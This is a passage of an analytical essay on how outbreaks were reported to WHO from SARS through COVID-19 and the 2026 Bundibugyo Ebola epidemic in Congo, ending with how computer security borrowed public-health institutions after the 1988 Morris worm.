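A week was too optimistic, since the typical delay in WHO's records from the late 1990s was 18 days. WHO received the email about Guangdong almost three months after the first known SARS patient fell ill.

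Even if Rodier was right about detection, some governments would still risk hiding an outbreak. In the earlier invented example, an outbreak costs a country $100 million if the world learns of it, and prompt reporting brings $20 million in help. Suppose a quarter of outbreaks die out before outsiders notice and WHO discovers the rest. Hiding then costs $75 million on average. If every report becomes public, reporting costs $80 million, so hiding is still slightly cheaper.

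But if the same quarter of outbreaks also stay out of the news when the government reports them, reporting costs only $55 million on average. A promise of confidentiality may therefore encourage reporting as much as the threat of exposure does, provided governments trust WHO to keep it. Some governments may not trust WHO to do so. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study in which some focal points were worried about how WHO might use their information.

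Fines would give a government that had already hidden an outbreak for two weeks even more reason to keep hiding it, and they might punish a poor country for failing to detect a disease that its clinics could not test for.

The weakness in Rodier's argument is that exposure forces a government to admit an outbreak but not to cooperate. By March 2003 WHO knew of a pneumonia outbreak in Guangdong but still lacked full access to the data. A newspaper can report that people are dying in a town, but WHO usually needs the government's permission to examine the patients and test their blood.

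## How the rules performed from 2009 to 2019

The first emergency under the new rules began in Mexico less than two years after they took effect. The response was much better than it had been to SARS, at least until other governments began closing their borders.

### Influenza in Mexico and California

In March 2009 Mexican doctors were seeing more influenza-like illness than they expected so late in the season. In La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people, health workers had counted 444 cases by 6 April. Local newspapers blamed pollution from the farms. On 10 April GPHIN, the Canadian news-monitoring network, alerted WHO, whose regional office asked Mexico to verify the reports. The Mexican focal point replied on 12 April, Easter Sunday. According to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an outside review committee,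 he confirmed the outbreak and said it might be a PHEIC under Annex 2.

The American notification depended a good deal on luck. On 1 April, a navy laboratory in San Diego that was testing an experimental diagnostic device found an influenza virus of no known subtype in a sample from a sick child. Two laboratories in Wisconsin examined the sample before the CDC identified a new virus of pig origin on 14 April. Three days later, the CDC found the virus in a second child. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) dates the American notification to 18 April, while *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013) dates it to 21 April. If the earlier date is right, the United States reported within about a day of confirming the second case, but three weeks after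 the first child fell ill.

At first, neither Mexico nor the United States knew that the other had the same disease. Mexican, Canadian and American officials held a teleconference on 16 April, and the Americans did not mention the virus that the CDC had identified two days before. Mexico then sent samples abroad. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States found the Californian virus in the samples, and on 25 April WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

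Zhang and colleagues estimate that the global alert could have come at most about a week earlier, when Easter travellers had already spread the virus too widely to contain. Two of the four authors had helped run Mexico's response, one as the country's focal point and the other as head of the national laboratory, so they had some interest in this conclusion. It is still plausible, because two Californian children with an odd influenza virus, or an outbreak of respiratory illness in one Mexican village, would not have looked exceptional at the end of winter. Influenza is also harder than SARS to stop by isolating patients.

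### Pork bans and quarantines

During the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, WHO advised governments not to close borders or restrict travel. Some cancelled flights to Mexico anyway, and others halted trade. Katz describes bans on American pork, although cooked pork does not transmit the virus, and the quarantine of North Americans who might never have been near a patient. One government defended its quarantine on the grounds that the United States and Mexico had not screened departing travellers, which WHO had not asked them to do. The United States also departed in part from WHO's advice when the CDC told Americans on 27 April to postpone non-essential trips to Mexico.

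Governments that failed to explain such restrictions to WHO faced no penalty, and the WHO review called this lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural shortcoming of the Regulations. Mexico had answered WHO promptly, over a holiday weekend, and lost flights and trade within two weeks. Its own closures of schools and businesses must have caused some of the economic damage, but health ministers elsewhere could still conclude, as they could after India's plague scare in 1994, that reporting an outbreak can lead to economic losses.

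### The charge that WHO overreacted

On 11 June WHO declared the outbreak a pandemic. The great majority of patients never needed hospital care, and critics began to accuse WHO of exaggerating the danger. People's Health Movement's *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* mentions suggestions that vaccine manufacturers had lobbied for the alleged overreaction. The harshest accusation was that WHO had declared a fake pandemic to enrich the industry. Margaret Chan said the review had cleared WHO of that allegation, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011).

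The review committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but it thought WHO had invited suspicion. One page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", while the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. WHO changed some of its online documents to fit the official definition without explaining why. To protect the Emergency Committee's members from outside pressure, it also kept their names secret for months, which made people wonder what it was hiding.

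WHO had little idea in April how deadly the virus was. On 24 April Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most unconfirmed, and 59 deaths, or about 6 per cent of cases. By 18 May laboratories had confirmed 3,103 cases in Mexico, with 68 deaths (about 2 per cent), and 5,123 in the United States, with five deaths (about 0.1 per cent). The most likely reason for most of the difference is that Mexican doctors had found the sickest patients first, while thousands of people with mild illness had not been counted.

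Declaring an emergency in April was therefore reasonable. The critics have a better case about the following months, when officials knew most infections were mild but WHO still had no consistent way to describe severity. Governments had spent years planning for H5N1 avian influenza, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, and many people associated the word "pandemic" with that disease.

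### Ebola in West Africa

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small boy in a village in south-eastern Guinea, fell ill in December 2013. Nobody recognised the disease until March 2014, when a French laboratory identified the virus. Guinea notified WHO on 23 March, with 49 known cases and 29 deaths. Margaret Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August, after more than 1,700 people had fallen ill in four countries.

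| | Influenza, 2009 | Ebola, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known case | 24 February 2009 | December 2013 |
| Laboratory identifies the virus | 14 April | March 2014 |
| First notification of a possible emergency | 12 April | 23 March |
| PHEIC declared | 25 April | 8 August |
| Days from notification to declaration | 13 | 138 |

The delay in recognising Ebola resembled the early history of HIV. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Global Health Risk Framework* (2016), Margaret Chan pointed out that Ebola deaths are hard to distinguish from deaths caused by Lassa fever, yellow fever, typhoid, dengue and cholera. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone also lacked the core capacities that the Regulations required. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) notes that the virus had reached Conakry, Guinea's capital,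 by the time the country's government recognised the outbreak.

WHO knew about the Ebola outbreak for 138 days before it declared an emergency. Cases fell in April, and some officials thought the outbreak was nearly over. When it grew again in late May, senior WHO staff discussed declaring an emergency. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show they worried that a declaration would antagonise the affected governments and harm their economies. WHO was also badly organised. Charles Clift of the London institute Chatham House told the workshop that commentators blamed poor cooperation between its headquarters and its African regional office, which did not convene health ministers until three months after laboratories had confirmed Ebola. The earlier complaints about influenza may also have made WHO more cautious, though this is difficult to prove.

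An independent panel that reviewed WHO's work in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable. Clift doubted that an earlier declaration would have changed much. He has a point, because a declaration brings only non-binding advice, and WHO had no substantial emergency fund. But it was the only formal alarm available, and governments sent far more help after August than before. Evidence from Nigeria, Senegal and Mali suggests that national capacity mattered more than the date of the declaration. All three quickly found their first imported cases and stopped or limited further spread, although they had the advantage of knowing which disease to look for. Nigeria's first patient arrived in July, before the declaration.

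The declaration did not make governments follow the rules. Several airlines suspended flights to West Africa, which delayed response teams and equipment. One affected government delayed visas for part of a WHO team, and another abruptly began reporting only confirmed cases, leaving out suspected ones. Margaret Chan had no power to overrule either government. She told the workshop she preferred to phone presidents privately because public criticism did not work.

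### What the United States reported

Most notifications concerned events far less serious than these. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* (Kohl, Arthur and colleagues, 2012) counts 24 American events on WHO's secure website by December 2011, about one every ten weeks. Twelve involved influenza. The others included outbreaks of salmonella and botulism, a case of Lassa fever, contaminated heparin (a drug that prevents blood clots) and an oil spill. None of these would have been reportable under the old list of three diseases.

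Uganda notified WHO of only one event, pandemic influenza, in the year before October 2009. It may have had few events worth reporting, but its focal point was not systematically using Annex 2, so some may have gone unreported.

### How quickly outbreaks came to light

In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010) estimated when 281 of 398 outbreaks confirmed by WHO between 1996 and 2009 began. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. The median time from the start to the first public communication fell from 40 days to 19.

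Kluberg and colleagues extended the series to 2014, for a total of 347 outbreaks. Over the whole period, the median time was 20 days to discovery and 32 to public communication. The chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on any given day rose by about 5.5 per cent a year, so it was roughly two and a half times as high at the end of the period as at the beginning. The chance of public communication rose by only 2.5 per cent a year. Progress had slowed since the first study, and Africa remained far behind, with medians of 27 days to discovery and 43 to public communication, compared with 5 and 19 in the Western Pacific.

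The 2005 rules may not be the reason outbreaks were discovered much faster after June 2007, when the rules took effect. When Kluberg and colleagues divided the data at June 2005 instead, two years before the rules took effect, the difference was even larger. Fear of another SARS and the growth of the internet could explain the improvement just as well. The time to public communication, which depends more on governments' willingness to speak, did not change significantly after 2007.

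Outbreaks in the least democratic quarter of the sample had a median of 10 days to discovery and 32.5 days to public communication. In the most democratic quarter, the medians were 17 and 23 days. One would expect this if some governments found outbreaks quickly and then kept them quiet. But the evidence is weak because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the two middle quarters do not fit a simple pattern.

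These studies also leave out outbreaks that WHO never listed and those with no known start date. These may well be the ones that took longest to find. Food poisoning, single cases and diseases that are always present in a country are excluded too. About 13 outbreaks a year qualified between 2010 and 2014, so a few that were found late could change a year's median considerably.

### The missed deadline and outside evaluation

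WHO asked governments about their core capacities before its 2011 review. Of the 194 states bound by the rules, 128 replied, and only about 10 per cent of those said they had all of the capacities in place. Fewer than 20 per cent of the 194 met the June 2012 deadline, according to *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*.

An assessment of Uganda in October 2009 illustrates what was missing. Wamala, Okot and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of core capacities for the International Health Regulations (IHR[2005])*, describe visits to 13 districts and 61 health facilities. A third of the facilities had no written case definitions, and none had an isolation ward. The country's list of notifiable diseases omitted SARS and new kinds of influenza, and its response teams had no experts on chemicals or radiation. Health facilities sent 73 per cent of their weekly reports to the district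 on time, and districts sent 68 per cent of theirs to the ministry on time. If these delays were unrelated, about half of the facilities' information reached the ministry on time.

The rules required poor countries to prepare for every kind of hazard within five years, without extra money and largely for the benefit of others. Uganda had trouble meeting them even though it had shown its interest in outbreaks by containing Ebola in 2000. Progress was faster where governments had both funds and a recent outbreak scare. China expanded its influenza network from 63 laboratories in 2005 to 441 in 2009, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*.

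WHO's figures on core capacities came from governments' own answers. Ministries could score themselves generously without being checked, and had to admit to breaking the rules if they reported shortfalls honestly. After Ebola, the National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) called for regular, independent, public assessments. WHO had introduced *joint external evaluations* in February of that year. A country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on indicators such as laboratory testing and reporting to WHO. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, discusses the evidence with local officials and agrees on final scores with them, which WHO publishes.

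By the end of 2019, more than 100 countries had volunteered to be scored with the help of outside experts. The experts make flattering scores harder to defend, but a government can still decline the visit, and the scores mostly measure whether a country has the right staff, plans and equipment. COVID-19 soon tested whether they also predict how a country will cope with an epidemic. In *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework*, Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues use a later standard that measures performance directly, by whether a country detects an outbreak within seven days, notifies the authorities within one day and responds within seven more.

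### The price of raising the alarm

WHO lost credibility by raising the alarm over a mild pandemic in 2009, and again by raising it too late over the deadly Ebola epidemic. After Ebola, Colin McIff of the US State Department warned the National Academies workshop that governments would look for solutions elsewhere if WHO failed to reform. An organisation that has to decide before it knows how dangerous a disease is will sometimes make each of these mistakes. It can limit the damage by explaining what it doesn't yet know, which WHO did poorly in 2009.

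The prospect of border restrictions made it harder to decide whether to declare a PHEIC. Ebola broke out in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, and the Emergency Committee advised three times against a declaration. In June 2019 its acting chair said that declaring an emergency would achieve little and might provoke restrictions that hurt the country. WHO declared the emergency that July, after the virus reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. The committee's fear was reasonable, but the definition of a PHEIC depends on the danger to other countries, not on how they might react to a declaration.

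The National Academy of Medicine proposed making outbreak alerts more routine. WHO would send governments a daily "watch list" of the most worrying outbreaks and publish a summary each week, so that being listed would carry less stigma. The Academy recognised that the lists might at first cause the overreactions they were meant to prevent. The countries listed early on would suffer from any overreactions, and they would need some assurance that their trading partners would eventually get used to the lists.

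## COVID-19 and the revised rules, 2020–2026

COVID-19 was much harder to contain than SARS or Ebola because people often infected others before they felt ill. If each person infects three others (R₀ = 3) and 40 per cent of this happens before or without symptoms (θ = 0.4), then even if everyone is isolated as soon as they develop symptoms, each person still infects 1.2 others on average (R = 1.2), and the outbreak grows. WHO later estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than normally would have.

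At the World Health Assembly's request, WHO's Director-General set up the Independent Panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), concludes that existing institutions failed to protect people and would fail again unless governments changed them.

### From Wuhan to the lost month

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
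| Early December 2019 | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan, a city in central China |
| 27 December | A hospital reports several cases of unexplained pneumonia to a district health office |
| 30 December | ProMED emails its subscribers about the outbreak |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission publishes a notice about 27 cases, and WHO learns of them |
| 10–11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
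| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's Emergency Committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | WHO's Director-General declares a PHEIC |
| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |

The 27 December report comes from a Chinese government white paper that *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarises. The virus had been spreading for some weeks by then, and *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* mentions evidence that it was in Wuhan in early November. WHO therefore learned of the outbreak perhaps four to eight weeks after it began, compared with the 12 weeks it had taken to receive the email about SARS in Guangdong.

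The same article says Chinese authorities informed WHO on 31 December. WHO later clarified that its own staff had found the Wuhan commission's notice online and then asked China to verify it. The right to use unofficial sources, which WHO gained in 2005, proved useful here.

Information emerged more slowly in January. Wuhan's health commission said there was no evidence that the virus passed from person to person, and on 11 January an expert sent from Beijing said its spread was "controlled". Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people. According to Medical Brief, the Panel thought WHO should have declared an emergency at the committee's first meeting on 22 January instead of waiting until 30 January.

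The Panel's harshest criticism was of what governments did next. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes its finding that February 2020 was "a lost month", when countries could still have taken steps to prevent a pandemic. It blamed the wealthy countries of Europe and North America most. (Chatham House has since used COVID-19 as a warning to governments about AI.)

An earlier declaration might not have helped much, since governments that did little for a month after 30 January would probably have done little after 22 January too. They knew about the outbreak and had the virus's genome, far more information than health ministers had in the early years of AIDS. Most countries lost at least as many weeks to slow decisions as to the delay in recognising the disease.

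Clark also criticised the Regulations for discouraging travel restrictions. The Irish Times' *WHO and global leaders could have averted Covid calamity, experts say* reports her telling journalists that earlier and wider restrictions would have seriously slowed the virus. Governments imposed them anyway, though late, and *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* notes that 174 countries and territories had some in place by 23 March 2020. Clark may be right about a virus like this one, but faster border closures would also make governments more reluctant to report outbreaks.

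### How Canada's warning network declined

GPHIN, the Canadian news-monitoring network, first detected more than half of the outbreaks WHO verified around 2000, but by 2019 it was much weaker. In *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, Witek and Schwartz (2022) explain the decline with a theory called *atrophy of vigilance*. According to the theory, people tighten their precautions after a disaster. If nothing else goes wrong, they begin to relax within a year or two, and many of the precautions lapse within a decade.

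Canada fits the theory well. SARS killed 44 people there, and the government responded by founding the Public Health Agency of Canada, which ran GPHIN, and by stockpiling masks. Years later, it changed the law so that the country's chief doctor advised the agency instead of running it. GPHIN's experts reported to managers who knew little about outbreak intelligence, and in late 2018, when no pandemic seemed imminent, officials told the network to focus on domestic matters. Spending on leases for stockpile warehouses fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, when closing one warehouse led to the disposal of two million expired masks.

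Each of these cuts was easy to defend at the time, because in a year without an outbreak, a good warning network produces much the same result as a bad one and costs far more.

The effect of the GPHIN cuts on the response to COVID-19 is less clear. Smits, Cambourieu and Ouimet (2023), in *Connections between health research systems and decision-making spaces*, write that the network failed to detect early clues. But a review panel appointed by Canada's government found that analysts spotted a news report about the outbreak on the night of 30 December and included it in their daily summary for Canadian officials, though GPHIN sent no alert to its international subscribers. The lack of an alert probably delayed other countries very little, because ProMED's deputy editor had already heard about the outbreak from a contact in Taiwan who followed Chinese social media, and WHO knew about it the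 next day. Canada may have lost more time, since its officials rated the risk as low until March.

Witek and Schwartz contrast Canada with South Korea, where an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in 2015. South Korea reformed its hospitals and began work on a general coronavirus test in 2017, which helped it test for COVID-19 early. But a recent scare doesn't always lead a country to stay prepared. The United States had an Ebola scare in 2014 and still cut its disease-control staff in China from about 47 to 14 before the pandemic. Witek and Schwartz suggest protecting such programmes with permanent watchdogs, such as the advisory councils that the American government required after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989.

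### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, and both later recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries.

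*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries. Neither the Index nor WHO's joint external evaluations predicted which countries would have fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected. People's trust in their government and in one another was a better predictor.

Recorded deaths are a poor basis for such comparisons, because countries that are badly prepared for epidemics are often bad at counting deaths too. Suppose a rich country records 2,000 deaths per million people and misses hardly any, while a poor country records 300 but really has 1,500. The poor country appears to have done almost seven times better, but its true death rate is only a quarter lower. Age also affects the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. If the poor country's population is so young that the same level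 of infection should cause only 500 deaths per million, it has done three times worse than the rich country.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made both corrections in *BMJ Global Health*, using *excess deaths*, the number above that expected from earlier years, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores on the Index had lower death rates, although the United States still did much worse than its score predicted.

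This is a better test than a comparison of official death counts, but it doesn't settle the matter. Several of the researchers worked for the organisations behind the Index. The 2022 study had also allowed for unreported infections and deaths, so undercounting alone doesn't explain why the two studies reached different results. Prepared countries also tend to be rich, and wealth protects people in ways unrelated to pandemic planning. The scores probably measure something useful about laboratories and hospitals, but they could not show whether a president would listen to scientists.

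### The 7-1-7 target

A more direct approach is to time how countries deal with actual outbreaks. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the CDC, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target: seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the health authority and seven to complete a set of first responses, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and beginning to treat patients safely.

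Bochner and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Global Health*, applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda:

| Stage | Events that met the target |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 (54%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 29 (71%) |
| First responses within 7 days | 20 (49%) |
| All three | 11 (27%) |

If success at each stage were independent of success at the others, only about 19 per cent of events would have met all three targets. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that some outbreaks were easier to handle at every stage, or that some health services were better at every stage.

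The delays also indicated where improvements were needed. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals, where staff might not suspect the disease or have a test for it. Most obstacles to notification were in district and provincial offices. A joint external evaluation can give a country a score of 3 for surveillance without identifying which office delayed the last report.

The study has two weaknesses. Frieden's organisation, Resolve to Save Lives, promotes the target and helped run the test. Officials can also time only the outbreaks they eventually find, so missing an outbreak completely does not lower a country's score. In *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), the Independent Panel complains more generally that countries now report under too many frameworks and learn too little from them.

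### The amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments revised the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The main addition was a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. This is a PHEIC caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require a faster and broader international response.

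Before the revision, WHO had used the same level of alert for Ebola in one part of Congo and for COVID-19. A second level now lets the Director-General tell governments that an outbreak may soon reach all of them. But the accompanying advice is still not binding, so a government could again delay its response, as happened in February 2020.

The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every state that had not rejected them. The United States, Italy and others rejected them, so the older text still applies to those states. The United States objected that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over American policy. The amendments also created a committee of states to help members carry out the rules, though it cannot punish anyone.

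In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, the World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. Its most contested part is a proposed system under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous microbes. Participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it free. The system addresses a grievance from 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 influenza samples to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

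This would give governments a reason to share what they find, which the Regulations have never done very well. But negotiators left the details to an annex, which was still pending in May 2026. States cannot sign the treaty until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the treaty takes effect only after sixty countries ratify it.

### American withdrawal and an African alarm

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and WHO lost its largest contributor. The legal researcher Reza Khabook writes in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that WHO had to cut programmes, including some in Congo and Uganda. The American government also cancelled about 80 per cent of the health grants from USAID, its foreign aid agency, and thousands of community health workers who had watched for unusual illness lost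 their jobs.

African governments had meanwhile begun to build their own system for declaring health emergencies. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared mpox a public health emergency of continental security. Mpox is a viral disease that causes fever and a painful rash, and a new strain was spreading from Congo. WHO declared a PHEIC the next day. WHO ended its emergency in September 2025, but Africa CDC kept its own in place.

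A second body that can raise the alarm is useful if WHO hesitates, as it did over Ebola in 2014, and African ministers may listen more readily to an African body. But the two could confuse people if they often disagree.

### Ebola in Congo, 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO's office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found social media reports of deaths around Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the north-eastern province of Ituri, according to WHO's *#Bundibugyo virus disease, #DRC (with exportation to #Uganda)* (2026). Ten days later, the government announced an Ebola outbreak. By then, officials had counted 246 suspected cases, and an infected man had died in Uganda's capital.

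allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) cites a local Red Cross report that described widespread fear in Mongbwalu over a series of deaths since 30 March. It also mentions genetic evidence and a CDC reconstruction that both point to the outbreak starting in February. If so, the virus spread for nine to eleven weeks before WHO noticed anything.

Doctors mistook early cases for malaria and other common diseases. Tests then missed the virus because the species responsible, Bundibugyo, is rare, and the rapid test in most Congolese laboratories detects only the usual species. WHO (2026) reports that a laboratory in Ituri tested 20 samples and found no Ebola virus, while the national laboratory in Kinshasa found it in eight. Similarly, in December 2002, Chinese laboratories correctly reported ordinary influenza while SARS was spreading.

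The samples also travelled slowly. Two that health workers took on 3 and 7 May did not reach Kinshasa until 14 May, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026). Congo's health minister said people had not raised the alarm because they thought the illness was mystical. The virologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe wanted to know why local politicians, nurses and churches had failed to report 80 deaths. He recalled that a bishop had given the warning in Kikwit in 1995.

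Congo missed the 7-1-7 target even on a generous reading. The earliest patient known in May, a health worker, had fallen ill by 24 April, 11 days before the alert. Laboratory confirmation took nine more days, though the target allows seven for all the first responses, including confirmation.

WHO's own decision was much faster. Its Director-General declared a PHEIC on 17 May, three days after Congo told WHO of the laboratory results, compared with 138 days in 2014. The May declaration was the first under the amended rules, and Khabook notes that it was also the first PHEIC that a Director-General declared before convening the Emergency Committee.

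Other governments reacted much as they had in earlier outbreaks. WHO advised every country to keep its borders open. Within days the United States barred travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Both measures covered South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases at the time but bordered countries that did. Khabook argues that such blanket bans probably break the Regulations.

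Critics also blamed the aid cuts for the late discovery. Oxfam said the cuts had left Congo "blind to Ebola". Having fewer health workers must have made detection harder, but in late 2025, after most of the American cuts, Congo had contained another Ebola outbreak, in Kasai province, at 64 cases. That outbreak involved the usual species, which the rapid tests could detect and which had a vaccine. The unsuitable tests and the fighting in Ituri therefore probably explain more of the difference than the cuts do, though nobody can say how much sooner the missing health workers would have noticed the deaths in Mongbwalu.

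The fast declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), one of a series of bulletins, gives 2,124 confirmed cases in Congo by 15 July. WHO's count rose to 8,728 by 6 October and 12,550 by 2 December, with 6,209 deaths. Uganda, under the same declaration, brought its outbreak under control within a few months. It had only a few imported cases to trace and knew which virus to look for.

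In principle, Ebola should be easier to contain than COVID-19, because Ebola patients are rarely infectious before they have symptoms. With θ close to zero, the formula for isolation becomes R = R₀(1 − ε). If each patient would otherwise infect two others, health workers need to prevent just over half of transmission to bring R below 1. But they can isolate only the patients they find, and two-thirds of confirmed deaths were still happening outside treatment centres in November, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). If isolation prevented only a third of transmission, R would be about 1.3.

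About 500 new cases were confirmed each week from August to early December, which suggests that each patient was infecting about one other person on average. A modest improvement in control might therefore have been enough to make the epidemic shrink. But health workers were following up only about 80 per cent of known contacts each week, against a target of 95 per cent. The rate was lowest in North Kivu, one of the provinces where armed conflict made the work more dangerous.

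## Public health as a model for computer security and AI institutions, 1988–2024

Computer scientists began borrowing from public health long before anyone proposed a World Health Organization for artificial intelligence. At first they took little more than vocabulary, such as "virus" and "infection". The first large outbreak on the internet then gave them some of the same problems that health ministries had faced with cholera and would later face with SARS.

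### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student at Cornell University released a program, later called the Morris worm, that copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. Within hours it infected up to 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those on the internet, according to an estimate in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The worm apparently did no permanent damage, but it copied itself so often that it overloaded the machines it reached.

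Six days later more than 75 researchers and officials met to share what they had learned. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) describes poor communication during the outbreak. Staff monitoring the military part of the network had seen no sign of the worm, because its traffic looked like routine activity. Harvard researchers struggled to reach sites that had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no expert who could tell which advice to trust. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away, as Gary Anthes recounts in *Communications of the ACM*.

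University experts still removed the worm from most sites in two days. Participants at the meeting recommended a coordination centre reachable at any hour, a response team and a central store for reports of infection. Two officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". DARPA adopted the idea under another name and set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November, 12 days after the outbreak.

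CERT had a five-person centre and more than 100 specialists on call. Like WHO's later outbreak network, GOARN, it coordinated experts who worked for other institutions. It had no authority over anyone, and could only recommend what the owner of an infected computer should do. GAO wanted the government to create a body to set security policy for the whole internet. That proposal and similar ones in 1991 and 1997 failed, according to *Malware and Disease*, a history that compares computer security with disease surveillance.

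### Response teams, identifiers and exchanges

CERT's founders expected other organisations to set up their own teams, and they did. In 1990 several teams formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams to share information across borders, and it has since grown to hundreds of members. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA officials, told Communications of the ACM that having many teams was better than creating a single team, because "nobody would trust that team sufficiently".

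Security experts also needed common names for software flaws. Two companies might describe the same flaw differently, so a customer with both companies' products could not tell whether the products had found one flaw or two. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, began to publish Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives each publicly known flaw its own number. WHO similarly standardises the names of diseases. But a flaw gets one number whether attackers never use it or use it to break into 100,000 computers, so the list does not show how many victims each flaw has had.

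The clearest attempt to copy a health institution came in 1998, when President Clinton issued a directive on protecting power grids, banks and other essential services from attack. It called for a centre where companies would share information about threats, and suggested the CDC as a model. Nobody built the centre, and industries instead set up at least 19 separate exchanges for sectors such as finance, energy and health care. Each could serve its own members well, but a hospital and a bank attacked in the same way might report to different exchanges, and neither exchange would know about both attacks.

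### Quarantine for infected computers

In October 2010 Scott Charney, a vice-president of Microsoft, made a more ambitious proposal for a worldwide "collective defense" against malicious software, modeled on public health. The main target was the *botnet*, a large group of infected home computers that a criminal controls without their owners' knowledge and uses to attack other people. Charney's paper argued that the owner of an infected computer should have to clean it before it got "unfettered access to the Internet" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach cure the Internet?*, 2010). Internet service providers would enforce the quarantine.

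In *The Plan to Quarantine Infected Computers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) takes up the medical comparison and gives four conditions for quarantine to work: people can easily recognise the infection, the separation is effective, only a minority need isolating, and the benefits exceed the costs. Universities and companies already met these conditions on their own networks, where they kept out any computer without current security updates until its owner installed them.

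The first condition, that little transmission happens before detection, also separated SARS from HIV. If each infected computer infects five others, and half of those infections happen before security software detects the original one, then even perfect quarantine leaves each computer infecting an average of 2.5 more. Charney accepted that his plan would work only against malicious software that security products could already detect.

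Schneier also pointed out that malware writers would design programs to evade a quarantine. The SARS coronavirus could mutate, but nobody was redesigning it to get past hospital screening. His other objections were political. Someone would have to decide which computers to cut off and hear appeals from their owners, some of whom might rely on the internet for telephone calls or a medical device. Once the mechanism existed, film companies would want to use it against piracy and governments might use it against speech. He still thought public health was the right way to look at the problem.

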